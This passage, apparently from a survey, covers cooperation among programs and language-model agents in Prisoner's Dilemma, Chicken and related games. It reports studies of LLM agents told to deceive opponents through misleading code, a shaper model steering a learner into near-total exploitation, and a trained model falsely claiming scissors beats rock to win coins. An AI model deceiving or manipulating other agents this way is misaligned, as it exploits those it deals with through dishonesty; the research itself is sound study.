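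Some of the programs that Duclaux and colleagues analyze form a simple hierarchy in which each exploits the one below it. The unconditional cooperator is at the bottom. EBot is next, and it tests how its partner would treat a constant defector, an unconditional cooperator and EBot itself. It exploits unconditional cooperators because they would cooperate even with a defector. TitForTatBot in turn exploits EBot. EBot cooperates with TitForTatBot because TitForTatBot passes its test, but TitForTatBot defects because EBot fails TitForTatBot's test by exploiting unconditional cooperators.

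A program called OBot exploits TitForTatBot, which cooperates with any partner that would cooperate with unconditional cooperators. OBot cooperates only with partners that would cooperate with both unconditional cooperators and constant defectors. It therefore cooperates with unconditional cooperators, which is enough to get TitForTatBot's cooperation, but defects against TitForTatBot because TitForTatBot would not cooperate with constant defectors. TitForTatBot's rule fails because a partner that cooperates with a third party may still defect against TitForTatBot. Anyone who reads the rule can see which third party they need to cooperate with.

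### Cooperating by default

An agent also needs a default for cases where it can't work out what its partner will do. Duclaux and colleagues show what can go wrong with a trusting default by comparing two programs. DupocBot, their version of FairBot (described above), defects unless it can prove that its partner will cooperate. CupodBot ("cooperate unless proof of defection") defects only if it can prove that its partner will defect. Both search for proofs only up to the same maximum length.

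CupodBot cooperates unless it can prove that its partner will defect, which seems to protect it against provable defectors. In 2022, Andrew Critch, Michael Dennis and Stuart Russell posed the open problem of what happens when CupodBot meets DupocBot. Duclaux and colleagues solved it in 2026 with an argument based on swapping cooperation and defection.

Neither program's code mentions points, so "cooperate" and "defect" are just two labels. The programs' axioms establish only that the labels stand for the numbers 0 and 1, without specifying which is which. Swapping the labels throughout a valid proof therefore gives another valid proof of the same length. The same swap turns DupocBot's code into CupodBot's and vice versa.

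1. DupocBot looks for a proof that CupodBot will cooperate with it. Exchanging the labels turns this into a proof that DupocBot will defect against CupodBot, which is what CupodBot is looking for.
2. Either both proofs exist within the limit or neither does, so the two searches succeed or fail together.
3. If both succeed, DupocBot cooperates and CupodBot defects. If both fail, each follows its default, so DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates. These are the only possible outcomes.
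4. The first outcome is impossible. DupocBot would have proved that CupodBot cooperates, but CupodBot would be defecting, and the axioms prove only true statements.

Both searches therefore fail, so DupocBot gets 5 points and CupodBot gets 0. Duclaux and colleagues prove that this holds for every limit the two programs share, and verified the argument with Lean, a program that checks proofs.

DupocBot and CupodBot have equally powerful proof searches, and both searches fail when the two programs play each other. DupocBot wins only because it defects after its search fails, while CupodBot cooperates. CupodBot was looking for a proof that DupocBot would defect, which was true, but raising both programs' search limits doesn't help CupodBot find that proof.

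When the limit is large enough, the programs earn the following points against each other and their own copies.

| Program | Against DupocBot | Against CupodBot |
|---|---|---|
| DupocBot | 3 | 5 |
| CupodBot | 0 | 1 |

DupocBot earns more than CupodBot whether the partner is DupocBot or CupodBot, so CupodBot would die out in any mixture of the two. Although CupodBot cooperates by default, two copies of it defect against each other, because by Löb's theorem each proves that the other will defect. CupodBot does better with EBot, and both get 3. DupocBot may not find a short enough proof that EBot will cooperate, in which case it defects and exploits EBot by accident.

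An agent that meets mostly cooperators might still think it reasonable to cooperate when unsure, since this beats mutual defection if the partner is more than one-third likely to cooperate. This reasoning holds if the unclear cases are a fair sample of all partners. But exploiters that can read the default have a reason to make themselves hard to predict. A programmer could make a program's move depend on a long calculation that the programmer already knows will lead to defection. If every proof of the calculation's answer is too long for CupodBot's search, CupodBot will cooperate and get 0. The partners about whom CupodBot can prove nothing may soon be mostly exploiters.

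DupocBot's default has the opposite effect on its partners. DupocBot doesn't cooperate with programs that are hard to understand, so an honest programmer has a reason to write simple code, and an exploiter gains nothing by writing complicated code. However, DupocBot also doesn't cooperate with honest programs that can't be made simple.

Trusting agents can nevertheless survive alongside careful ones. Duclaux and colleagues simulated populations of eight programs, including all those described above. Programs that earned more than average became more common. The payoffs were 3, 2, 0 and −1, with 3 for exploiting a cooperator. Every population ended in full cooperation. In some, only DupocBot survived, but in most it shared the population with unconditional cooperators and TitForTatBot. All three cooperate with one another and earn the same, so nothing in the simulation favours one over the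 others.

A constant defector or EBot could invade a population of unconditional cooperators, and OBot could invade a population of TitForTatBots, but none of the eight programs earns more against DupocBot than DupocBot earns against itself. Duclaux and colleagues also found that when players can choose among these programs at random, each player chooses DupocBot at least one time in nine in every equilibrium with full cooperation. So Danielson was right that unconditional cooperators need some protection against exploiters, but the agents that protect them don't have to exploit them too.

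### Imitating a recognition signal

Conditional cooperators can try to recognize each other by a signal instead of analyzing each other's rules. The game theorist Arthur Robson studied this idea in 1990, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls it a "secret handshake".

Start with a population in which everyone defects and gets 1 point. A few mutants appear who give a signal, cooperate with anyone else who gives it and defect against everyone else. They get 1 point from the original defectors, as the defectors do from each other, and 3 points from their own kind. If their share of the population is *x*, they average

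$$1+2x$$

points while the defectors still get 1, so the handshake spreads until everyone uses it.

The signal now tells an exploiter exactly what to imitate. A mimic gives the signal and then defects. If mimics make up a share *m* of the population, they average

$$5(1-m)+m$$

and the honest signallers average

$$3(1-m)$$

Mimics score higher than honest signallers at every value of *m*. Once they have replaced the honest signallers, everyone scores 1 point again and the signal no longer predicts cooperation. Robson concluded that in a Prisoner's Dilemma a handshake can only delay universal defection. It has a lasting effect in the stag hunt, where a player whose partner cooperates does best by cooperating too, so a mimic gains nothing by defecting.

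Santos and colleagues later pointed out that a second signal can restore cooperation. Mutants with a new handshake can take over the population of mimics, just as the first handshakers took over the original defectors. Mimics of the second signal will eventually appear, but by then there may be no mimics of the first signal left, so the first handshake can return. The population alternates between cooperation and defection. They found that cooperation predominates in finite populations if there are many signals and mutations are slow enough.

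These recoveries work because a new mimic takes time to appear. If agents can read each other's rules, the first exploiter to meet a handshaker can look up the signal. Publishing the rule may therefore remove the delay that this kind of cooperation depends on.

A 2004 tournament shows how useful a signal can be while outsiders don't know it. The tournament marked the twentieth anniversary of Axelrod's book on the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. A team from the University of Southampton submitted more than half of the 223 accepted programs, and one of its programs won. Such a team can have its programs open with a short sequence of moves that works as a password. Most of these programs are helpers. They cooperate with the team's main program while it defects against them, and they defect against all outsiders to lower their scores. A longer password is harder to give by accident but uses up more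 moves.

The entrants in this tournament could see one another's moves but not one another's code. An outsider who had read a helper's code could have given the main program's password and then collected 5 points per move from every helper, because the helpers would have treated it as they were programmed to treat the main program.

Excluding known exploiters doesn't protect cooperators from mimics. *The problem of opportunity* (Goodman, 2023) distinguishes overt free riders from mimics, which feign cooperative preferences and defect once they have tricked a partner into cooperating. In the paper's first simulation, which contained only overt free riders, strong reciprocity (cooperating and punishing those who don't) removed them and kept cooperation high. But a mimic looks like a cooperator until it defects, and in a one-shot game its victim has no later move to punish it.

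### Requiring an exact copy

A conditional cooperator can defeat mimics by making the whole program the signal. CliqueBot, the program that cooperates only with an exact copy of itself, does this. An exploiter can copy all of CliqueBot's code, but then it is CliqueBot and will cooperate. If it changes even one line so that it defects, the code no longer matches and CliqueBot defects too. A handshake can be separated from the cooperation that is supposed to follow it, whereas in CliqueBot's code the two come together. (The partner must of course run the code that it shows.)

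This security has serious drawbacks. CliqueBot defects against cooperators whose code differs from its own, and it can't easily be improved. Suppose a population of CliqueBots contains several versions that differ only in minor corrections. An agent gets 3 points from its own version and 1 from any other, so if its version makes up a share *x* of the population, it averages 1 + 2*x* points. Two equally common versions earn 2 points each, and ten earn 1.2. A corrected version that starts with 1 percent of the population earns 1.02 points while the old one earns 2.98. Everyone would have to switch at the same moment, so the population may be stuck with whatever errors it began with.

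DupocBot resists mimicry without requiring identical code, because a partner that provably cooperates with it can't defect. But it has this flexibility only with partners whose behavior it can prove.

### Language models that rewrite their programs

In all these examples, somebody chose the programs before the game began. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner let language models write their own programs, read an opponent's program and then revise their own. They wanted to see whether models would exploit what they read, and whether the exploited models could respond in time.

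Two agents, both based on the model Kimi-K2, played each other for ten rounds. In each round, each agent described a strategy in ordinary language and then wrote a Python program to carry it out. The two programs played a ten-move game, and each could inspect the other's code while it ran. Before the next round, each agent saw the results and its opponent's latest program. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner repeated each match ten times.

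Each agent had one of three goals. Self-interested agents were to maximize their own points. Cooperative agents were to do so without deceiving or exploiting their opponents. Deceptive agents could mislead opponents through the logic or presentation of their code when useful. Even the cooperative agents were not unconditional cooperators, because their goal was still to maximize points and they could defend themselves.

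The agents played the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, with the payoffs used here, and the Coin Game, in which a red player and a blue player move around a grid and collect red and blue coins. A player gains 1 point by taking a coin of its own colour but loses 2 if the opponent takes one. Players cooperate by leaving each other's coins alone.

Cooperative, deceptive and self-interested agents all generally did best against cooperative opponents. Deceptive and self-interested agents exploited cooperative ones, but only moderately. Deceptive agents didn't do much better than their opponents, even though they were allowed to mislead them.

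A second language model, GPT-4o, classified how the agents responded to their opponents' previous programs. Cooperative agents mostly wrote countermeasures, and they were also the main users of direct imitation, which means copying part of the opponent's logic. Deceptive agents made the most attempts at exploitation, and only they often used feints, programs meant mainly to mislead the opponent. Self-interested agents combined exploitation with defence. GPT-4o judged that fewer than one in ten of the programs written after the first round were independent of what the opponent had done.

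Exploitation remained moderate partly because an agent that used a new trick against a cooperative opponent also revealed the trick, and the opponent could block or copy it in the next round. CupodBot can't do this because its match ends after one move. The contests therefore show that revealing a rule does less harm to an agent that can revise it, but they provide little evidence about an agent that has to commit to one rule.

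These results also test code reading less than they first appear to. The programs inspected their opponents' code most in the first round and much less afterwards. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, the programs became simpler over time as agents settled on variants of tit for tat, which don't need to read an opponent's code. In the Coin Game, they mostly grew more complex. One deceptive agent wrote a program that listed its possible moves, simulated a greedy reply to each and chose the move with the best resulting score.

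Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then calculated which goals would spread if more successful agents became more common. In the Coin Game, self-interested agents displaced cooperative and deceptive agents from every starting mixture. The repeated Prisoner's Dilemma had more than one stable state, including a population of only cooperative agents and a population of only deceptive ones. The goal that prevailed depended on how common each was at the start.

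Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner suggest that cooperative agents could compete in the Prisoner's Dilemma because strategies like tit for tat are effective and easy to program. A comparable strategy for the Coin Game has to track positions, coins and an opponent's route. If they are right, cooperative agents struggled in that game partly because they lacked programming skill, and stronger models might do better. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner's calculation can't show whether this is true, because it used average scores from earlier games among the three kinds of Kimi-K2 agent, and no agent could write a better program as the population changed.

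## Leading a predictable responder: commitment, extortion and learned steering

The language models that rewrote their programs could protect themselves because they could respond to what an opponent had done. But a partner can lead an agent that always responds in its own best interest. If the partner knows how the agent will respond, it can commit first to the behavior that brings the response it wants.

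### Going first in Chicken

In Chicken, two drivers head toward each other, and each can swerve or go straight. Suppose each gets 2 points if both swerve. If only one swerves, that driver gets 1 and the other gets 3. If neither swerves, they crash and both get 0. Neither move dominates, unlike defection in the Prisoner's Dilemma. A driver should go straight if the other will swerve, and swerve if the other will go straight. The game has two equilibria in which neither driver randomizes, and each driver prefers the one in which the other swerves.

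In Chicken, a driver who visibly throws the steering wheel out of the window gets the better outcome, because the other driver can then only swerve for 1 point or go straight for 0, and so swerves. Philipps's Bully, which does the opposite of whatever its partner does, is easy to exploit. It gets 3 points against a partner who always swerves but only 1 against a partner who always goes straight, and a partner who knows its rule does better by always going straight.

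In Chicken, being able to predict the other driver can leave a player worse off. Kovařík and colleagues consider games of this kind in which one player always simulates the other, because somebody subsidizes the simulation. The simulated driver can safely go straight, since the simulator will find out in time to swerve. This removes the simulator's favorite equilibrium, in which the other driver swerves. The simulator gains 1 point if the two would otherwise have crashed, but loses 2 if the other driver would otherwise have swerved.

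### A player that loses by being able to predict

In Chicken, it's unclear what would have happened without the simulation. Kovařík and colleagues therefore also describe a "commitment game", which has only one equilibrium when neither player can simulate the other.

| | Column player chooses left | Column player chooses right |
|---|---|---|
| Row player chooses up | Row 0, column 3 | Row 1, column 2 |
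| Row player chooses down | Row 2, column 1 | Row 0, column 0 |

The column player gets 1 more point from left than from right, whatever the row player does. The row player expects left and chooses down, so the row player gets 2 and the column player gets 1.

If the row player can now simulate the column player for free, the column player still gets 1 point by choosing left, because the row player sees this and chooses down. But if the column player chooses right, the row player's best response is up, which gives the column player 2 points and the row player only 1. The column player therefore chooses right, even though left is usually better for it, because the row player will see that choice and respond to it.

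The row player doesn't have to simulate, and the original equilibrium still exists when simulation is free, but it is fragile. If there is any chance that the column player will choose right by mistake, the row player does better by simulating than by choosing down without simulating. Once the row player always simulates, the column player does better by choosing right. A subsidy for simulating eliminates the original equilibrium.

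The row player can still end up worse off if each simulation takes 0.1 points from its payoff. In one equilibrium, the column player chooses left 5 percent of the time and the row player simulates half the time. The row player then averages 0.95 points, less than half of what it gets when it can't simulate. Simulation helped both sides in the game between Alice and the AI assistant because Alice's best response to a cooperative AI benefited her and was also what Bobble wanted. In this game, the response the column player wants leaves the row player worse off than it would be without simulation.

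### Refusing an unfair commitment

Kovařík and colleagues assume that a player who simulates always plays its best response to what it finds. They acknowledge that this limits where their results apply, because a responder might refuse to do so. Suppose the row player's rule is to choose down even when it sees that the column player has chosen right. A column player who knows this expects 0 from right and 1 from left, so it chooses left, and the row player gets its 2 points back.

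Refusing does the row player no harm as long as it deters the column player. But the column player may be unable to read the rule, or may have fixed its choice before the row player's rule existed. In Chicken, refusing then means driving straight at someone who will not swerve. The row player gets 0 points instead of the 1 it could have had by giving in. The column player loses 2 points, but this doesn't help a row player that cares only about its own score.

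The responder can lose less by refusing only some of the time. If the row player gives in with probability *a* when the column player chooses right, the column player averages 2*a* points from right and 1 from left, so it does better with left when *a* is below one half. A row player who gives in 49 percent of the time therefore deters a column player who knows the rule, and averages 0.49 points against one who chooses right anyway. In Chicken, a driver who commits to going straight averages 3*a*, compared with 2 if both swerve, so the responder can give in almost two-thirds of the time and still deter this.

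Deciding which commitments are unfair is harder. Chicken has an obvious compromise, in which both drivers swerve, but the commitment game has none. If the column player doesn't commit to right, the row player gets 2 points and the column player gets 1. If the column player commits and the row player gives in, the row player gets 1 and the column player gets 2. A row player who refuses to give in is insisting on the first division, which is just as unequal. Refusal is itself a commitment, and if each player holds out for the division that favors it, both get 0.

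### Exploiting tit for tat in the last round

When two players meet repeatedly, a responder can refuse bad treatment at less loss to itself by answering a defection in one round with a defection in the next. Tit for tat does only this, and it is usually enough. With the Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, a player who defects once against tit for tat and then cooperates again gets 5 and then 0 instead of 3 both times.

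But tit for tat can't punish a defection in the last round. In a game of ten rounds, a player who always cooperates with it gets 30 points. A player who defects only in the tenth round gets 32 and leaves tit for tat with 27. Defecting from the ninth round on is no better than always cooperating, because tit for tat then defects in the tenth. A player who knows both the rule and the number of rounds should therefore cooperate for nine rounds and defect in the tenth.

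If two players both reason this way, both are sure to defect in the tenth round. Nothing they do in the ninth can change that, so they should defect in the ninth as well. The same argument, called backward induction, applies to the eighth round and eventually to the first, leaving each player with 10 points. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, it requires each player to be certain that the other is rational, certain that the other is certain of this, and so on. Each must also keep expecting the other to defect rationally, even after the other has cooperated eight times in a row. Even a slight doubt about any of this can make it rational to cooperate for much of the game. In practice, people in long games of a known length behave much as they do when the length is uncertain, except in the last few rounds.

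A known tit-for-tat player that ends up with 27 points has therefore done quite well, considering that backward induction would have given it 10.

If the game can end after any round, players can't predict which round will be the last. Even then, always cooperating is the best policy against tit for tat only if the chance of another round is at least two-thirds. If that chance is one quarter, a player who always cooperates expects 4 points in total, while one who always defects expects 5.33.

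### Forcing an unequal division

Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, proved that one player can force an unequal division on the other in a long game with no known end. One might expect tit for tat and similar rules to keep both players' shares roughly equal in such a game.

The extortioner in their example needs to remember only the previous round. The table gives its probability of cooperating after each of the four outcomes. The third column is the difference between this probability and the extortioner's last move, counting cooperation as 1 and defection as 0. The fourth column uses each player's surplus, its payoff minus the 1 point from mutual defection.

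| Previous round | Chance that the extortioner cooperates next | Change from its last move | Extortioner's surplus minus 3 times the victim's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 11/13 | −4/26 | −4 |
| Only the extortioner cooperated | 1/2 | −13/26 | −13 |
| Only the victim cooperated | 7/26 | +7/26 | +7 |
| Both defected | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In every row, the third column is the fourth divided by 26. Over a long game, the changes in the third column must average out to zero, because the extortioner's rate of cooperation can't keep rising or falling forever. The fourth column must therefore average zero too. If *E* is the extortioner's average score and *V* is the victim's, this means that

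$$E - 1 = 3(V - 1)$$

The victim's behavior affects how often each row occurs but not the numbers in it, so the victim can't escape the relation by changing its strategy. Press and Dyson prove that neither a longer memory nor switching quickly between strategies helps. Their own derivation uses a determinant that becomes zero, so they call such rules zero-determinant strategies.

If the victim always cooperates, the extortioner cooperates in 7 rounds out of 11. The extortioner then averages about 3.73 points per round and the victim about 1.91.

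The extortioner can choose a factor other than 3. If the factor is χ and the victim always cooperates, the scores are

$$E = \frac{2+13\chi}{2+3\chi} \qquad V = \frac{12+3\chi}{2+3\chi}$$

With a factor of 5, the extortioner gets 3.94 and the victim 1.59. As the factor grows, the extortioner's score approaches 4.33 and the victim's approaches 1, which the victim could get by always defecting. An extortioner must therefore leave its victim some reason to cooperate. With a factor of 1, both players get the same score, and tit for tat is one of the rules that enforce this.

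### Why an adapting victim gives in

Any change that raises the victim's score raises the extortioner's by three times as much. With the extortioner in the table, both players get 1 point per round if the victim always defects. If the victim cooperates at random half the time, it gets 1.52 and the extortioner gets 2.56. The victim does best by always cooperating, even though this also maximizes the gap between their scores.

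A victim that looks only at its own score will therefore tend to drift toward full cooperation. Press and Dyson simulated a victim that repeatedly made small changes to its strategy, each of which raised its own score, against an extortioner with a factor of 5. In every run, both the victim and the extortioner ended up with the highest score they could get, though Press and Dyson didn't prove that this always happens.

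A victim that understands the strategy may behave differently, because it sees that the extortioner has a choice too. The game then resembles the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide some money and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. If the victim of the extortioner in the table defects until the terms improve, it loses 0.91 points per round and the extortioner loses 2.73.

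The refusal makes sense only if the extortioner is watching and can change its rule. If the extortioner has fixed its strategy and "gone to lunch", as Press and Dyson put it, the victim gains nothing by resisting, like a driver facing a car without a steering wheel. Publishing the extortioner's code could make this worse, because a victim who reads it can see that the program cannot change its terms.

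Tit for tat resists extortion without having to recognize it. In *Zero-Determinant Strategies in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Shulman (2012) points out that tit for tat's ordinary retaliation leads to mutual defection against an extortioner. Tit for tat keeps the two scores equal, while the extortioner keeps its surplus three times as large as its partner's, so both surpluses must be zero. If the extortioner switches to a fairer rule and cooperates again, tit for tat immediately cooperates too. An extortioner that can read its partner's rule should therefore extort only partners that adapt to raise their own scores.

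### Extortioners in a population

Two extortioners can't both get the larger share. If each forces its own surplus to be three times the other's, both surpluses are zero and both players get 1 point. Karl Sigmund and Martin Nowak made this objection in a reply to Press and Dyson's *On "Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Contains Strategies That Dominate Any Evolutionary Opponent"* (2012). If extortion succeeds, others will copy it, and extortioners will meet each other more often.

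Extortioners can do badly even when they are rare. Suppose a single extortioner with a factor of 3 enters a population of tit-for-tat players and fully adapting victims. It gets 1 point per round against tit-for-tat players and 3.73 against adapting victims, while a tit-for-tat player gets 3 against either. The extortioner outscores tit-for-tat players only if more than 73 percent of its partners are adapting victims.

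Shulman describes a tournament in which Alexander Stewart and Joshua Plotkin tested an extortioner with a factor of 2. It won more of its matches than any other strategy except constant defection, but only constant defection had a lower total score. Tit for tat, by contrast, never outscores its partner but collects many points from partners who cooperate.

A player can also use the mathematics behind extortion for a fairer arrangement, by setting its partner's average score anywhere between 1 and 3. For example, a player who cooperates with probability 1 after mutual cooperation, 0.8 after its partner exploits it, 0.3 after exploiting its partner and 0.2 after mutual defection holds the partner's average at 3. Press suggests that two players who understand this could agree to set each other's scores to 3, and to lower the other's score temporarily if it breaks the agreement. Neither would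 gain by defecting, since neither can affect its own score. But the first step requires trust, because a player who uses this example strategy against a constant defector gets only 0.5 points per round while the defector gets 3.

### How people respond to extortion

*Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma* (Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski, 2014) reports an experiment in which 60 biology students each played 60 rounds against a computer program. The students didn't know what they were playing against or how long the game would last. Half faced an extortioner with a factor of 3 or 1.5. The other half faced a generous program, which also forced a relation between the scores but took the larger share of the loss whenever the players fell short of mutual cooperation. Against every program, a student could earn the most by always cooperating.

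| | Against extortioners | Against generous programs |
|---|---|---|
| Students' cooperation in the first ten rounds | 30.3% | 53.0% |
| Students' cooperation in the last ten rounds | 39.7% | 76.0% |
| Students' cooperation overall | 34.2% | 67.7% |
| Students who refused to cooperate in the last ten rounds | One in three | One in 30 |

The extortioners earned more than the students they played against, but the generous programs earned over 18 percent more than the extortioners. A student who cooperated 10 percent less against the stronger extortioner lost about 1.1 cents per round and cost the program 2.9 cents.

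Hilbe and colleagues doubt that the students were simply slow to learn, because the generous programs were just as complicated and offered similar rewards for cooperating. They think many students were willing to earn less for the sake of fairness. A simpler habit, copying the partner's last move, could also account for much of the difference. Students cooperated 81 percent of the time after their partner had cooperated and 22 percent after it had defected. The extortioners opened with a defection and continued to defect often, so students who copied them would have cooperated less without meaning to punish anyone.

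Extortion did better in later experiments. In *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* (2016), participants had longer to learn and knew that their partner was a computer. They eventually cooperated about as much with extortionate programs as with generous ones, and more than half of the extortionate programs averaged more than mutual cooperation would have earned them. These results fit Press and Dyson's argument that resisting extortion is pointless when the partner can't change its strategy.

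People also try extortion themselves. In *Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff*, D'Arcangelo, Andreozzi and Faillo (2021) found that they succeeded only in games where extortion was part of an equilibrium. In other games, their attempts made cooperation collapse. Power over one's partners also helps. In *Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment* (2016), one player in each group could replace a partner. Those who used this power to extort earned 27.1 cents and their partners earned 16.1, while those who didn't extort earned 22.1. According to *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain* (2019), extortioners are harder to discipline when they earn a bonus for being more competitive. A victim's refusal to cooperate then threatens them less, because it lowers both scores but leaves the extortioner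 ahead.

### Learning agents that steer other learners

Press and Dyson's extortioner never changes its rule. It relies on the victim learning but doesn't need to track that learning. In opponent shaping, by contrast, an agent is trained to influence what another agent learns. Most learning agents treat their partner as a fixed part of the environment. A shaper can exploit this by choosing moves for their effect on the rule its partner will have learned several games later.

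Jakob Foerster and colleagues introduced the idea in 2018 with a method called LOLA, which includes the opponent's next learning step in the agent's calculations. Two LOLA agents that trained together learned to play tit for tat. But LOLA requires knowledge of how the opponent learns, and it accounts for only one learning step. Later methods treat a whole series of games as one long game, so the agent can discover by trial and error which early moves raise its later rewards.

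Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, adapted this approach to language models and called it ShapeLLM. Both agents were copies of a small Google model, gemma-2-2b-it. They played series of five 20-round games. The ordinary learner saw only the last round and updated its strategy after every game. The shaper also saw how often each outcome had occurred so far in the series, and it updated only after all five games, to maximize its total score. This let it learn from how its partner had changed during the series.

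| Game | Two ordinary learners | Shaper | Its partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma | 1.00 each | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Repeated Chicken | 2.00 each on average | 2.98 | 1.01 |

In Chicken, each pair of ordinary learners settled on one driver always swerving for the other, and either driver could end up swerving. Early in training, the shaper began to swerve less and its partner learned to swerve, which gave the shaper the same advantage a driver gets by throwing away the steering wheel.

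The Prisoner's Dilemma result goes beyond extortion. An exploiter gets 4 points in this version, so the shaper was exploiting its partner almost every round. The partner ended up with much less than the 1 point per round it could have earned by always defecting, and no victim responding sensibly would accept that. The shaper first cut its cooperation sharply, then held it steady for a while to keep the partner cooperating, and finally withdrew nearly all of it. Partners that cooperated less at the start needed longer encouragement, but the shaper exploited them almost as fully. Giving an ordinary learner a summary of the current game did not produce the same effect, so the extra information alone doesn't explain the shaper's success.

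A shaper can also lead its partner to a better outcome. Garcia Segura and colleagues changed the shaper's payoffs in the Prisoner's Dilemma so that it valued mutual cooperation most, without changing its partner's payoffs. The partner then averaged 2.86 points, whereas the same kind of learner averaged 0.10 with a shaper that had a different goal. In the stag hunt, pairs of ordinary learners averaged 1.30 points each because most of them settled for the safe option. When one player was a shaper, both players averaged 3.96.

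These agents could only choose between two moves and couldn't talk. Garcia Segura and colleagues tested a single small model, so it's unclear whether larger models are easier or harder to steer.

### Training language models to resist exploitation

Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, tried to train models that cooperate but are hard to exploit. They first found that ordinary reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded behavior more likely, made models less cooperative. Several families of language models started out fairly cooperative in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma but became greedy when each agent trained to maximize its own reward.

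They also designed a game with conversation, called Trust-and-Split. In each round, two players are dealt rock-paper-scissors hands and divide ten coins. Each coin is worth 10 points to the player with the winning hand and 1 point to the other. Each player sees only its own hand, so they exchange messages before requesting coins. If they request more than ten in total, the game divides the coins in proportion to their requests. Two players who are honest and always give all the coins to whoever values them more average 50 points each per round, while two who always ask for all ten average 27.5.

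Piche and colleagues trained a small model against GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger OpenAI model with a fixed strategy and low reasoning effort. After about 50 training steps, the small model began to exploit it. For example, the small model claimed that scissors beat rock, so the larger model should ask for less. GPT-OSS-120B went along with this, although the rules of rock-paper-scissors were enough to show the claim was false.

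Their remedy is a training method called Advantage Alignment. An action's advantage is how much better it turned out than the agent's average result in that situation. Ordinary training encourages an action in proportion to the agent's own advantage, *A*. If *B* is the partner's advantage from the same round, Advantage Alignment uses

$$A_t + \beta\gamma B_t \sum_{k<t}\gamma^{t-k}A_k$$

The sum is over the agent's own earlier advantages, with the most recent weighted most heavily. The parameter γ sets how quickly the weight on older rounds shrinks, and β sets the weight of the added term. If the agent has been doing well, the sum is positive, and training favors actions that also help the partner. If it has been doing badly, the sum is negative, and training favors actions that hurt the partner. The agent therefore learns to reward good treatment and punish bad treatment.

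In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, the trained agents cooperated with their own copies and with constant cooperators. Against constant defectors, they lost the first round and then defected. Without the added term, the same training led to mutual defection. In Trust-and-Split, unconditional cooperators averaged 17.5 points against greedy agents, who got 50.6. Agents trained with Advantage Alignment held the greedy agents to 30.0 and got 26.2 themselves, nearly as much as greedy agents get from each other. They also took some advantage of unconditional cooperators, scoring 44.9 points to the cooperators' 37.1, though far less than Danielson's reciprocal cooperator would.

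When a new agent trained against an Advantage Alignment agent whose strategy no longer changed, it learned to cooperate because it couldn't find a strategy that scored higher. Like an extortioner, the Advantage Alignment agent followed a fixed rule that others adapt to, but the best response to its rule gives both sides a good score.

The method isn't reliable yet. Two of the eight training runs produced greedy agents, and the same settings failed completely on a model from another family. Training also requires access to the partner's rewards, although the finished agent doesn't need them. Piche and colleagues tested their agents against greedy opponents and ordinary learners, but not against a shaper trained to change what the agents learn. This omission matters less for an agent that has stopped learning than for one that still learns from its partners.

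### Cooperative models in repeated tournaments

Some models cooperate so predictably that nobody has to steer them. In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) entered language models in repeated Prisoner's Dilemma tournaments with ten standard strategies, including tit for tat. Each tournament had five phases, and after each phase, more successful strategies gained copies while less successful ones lost them. The models were given the probability that a match would end after each round.

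| Chance of ending after each round | Gemini 2.5 Flash's cooperation rate | GPT-4o mini's cooperation rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 85.2% | 87.6% |
| 25% | 76.8% | 87.1% |
| 75% | 2.2% | 95.7% |

When the chance of the game ending is 10 or 25 percent, cooperating is still the best policy against tit for tat, and both models remained competitive. At 75 percent, cooperating is no longer the best policy. Gemini switched to almost constant defection and grew from 2 copies to 16 in a population of 24. GPT-4o mini became even more cooperative and disappeared after the second phase. One of its written explanations included the 75 percent chance of ending but still favored cooperating because this might build trust.

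The two models' average scores per move in that tournament were close, at 2.207 for Gemini and 2.171 for GPT-4o mini. But GPT-4o mini played only in the first two phases, when there were still plenty of cooperators. Gemini's average includes the later phases, when nearly all its partners were defectors.

Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each tournament only once, and today's models are far more capable than the ones they tested. Their results support the claim that models can have distinct habits more strongly than the claim that any company's current models still have these particular habits.

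Their last tournament had three language models, a program that guesses its opponent's strategy from past moves, and an agent that moves at random. Each match had a 10 percent chance of ending after each round. Gemini cooperated 92.5 percent of the time, more than in any other tournament, but only 9 percent of the time in the round after a partner exploited it. The corresponding rates after exploitation were 47 percent for GPT-4o mini and 63 percent for Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku. Claude grew from four copies to five, although its forgiveness seemed easy to exploit, while GPT-4o mini, which forgave less, fell from four to three.

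## How much of a rule to reveal

A conditional cooperator defeats the purpose of its rule by hiding it, because an opaque agent can't earn its partner's cooperation and ends up with the same 1 point as a constant defector. Revealing the rule is risky, though, because exploiters, extortioners and drivers who commit first can all do more harm to an agent whose rule they know.

Revealing a rule also does little harm if the rule has no weakness to exploit. Someone who reads DupocBot's code learns that it cooperates only with partners that provably cooperate with it, and can gain from knowing this only by cooperating. The programs that lost points when others read them had a weakness that others could exploit, such as CupodBot's rule of cooperating by default.

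### Trust games

Kovařík and colleagues prove that checking can help both sides in a whole class of games. Suppose the player who might be checked could commit to one action in full view of the other, who would then make its own best response. In a generalized trust game, this would leave both players better off than any equilibrium of the original game. Lack of trust is then the only obstacle to cooperation. The theorem states that if the fee for checking is low enough, there is an equilibrium with some checking in which both players do better than in any equilibrium without it. (It also requires that when the checking player has several equally good responses, the other player is indifferent between them.)

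Hume's farmers play a game of this kind. If the second farmer could commit to returning help, the first would help and both would get 3 points instead of 1. Suppose instead that the first farmer can give up *k* points to learn the second's rule. In the equilibrium with checking, the first farmer checks half the time and otherwise helps without checking, while the second plans to cheat with probability *k*. The first averages 3 − 3*k* points and the second averages 3. If *k* is 0.1, for example, the first averages 2.7. As *k* approaches zero, so does the probability of cheating, and the first farmer's average rises toward 3.

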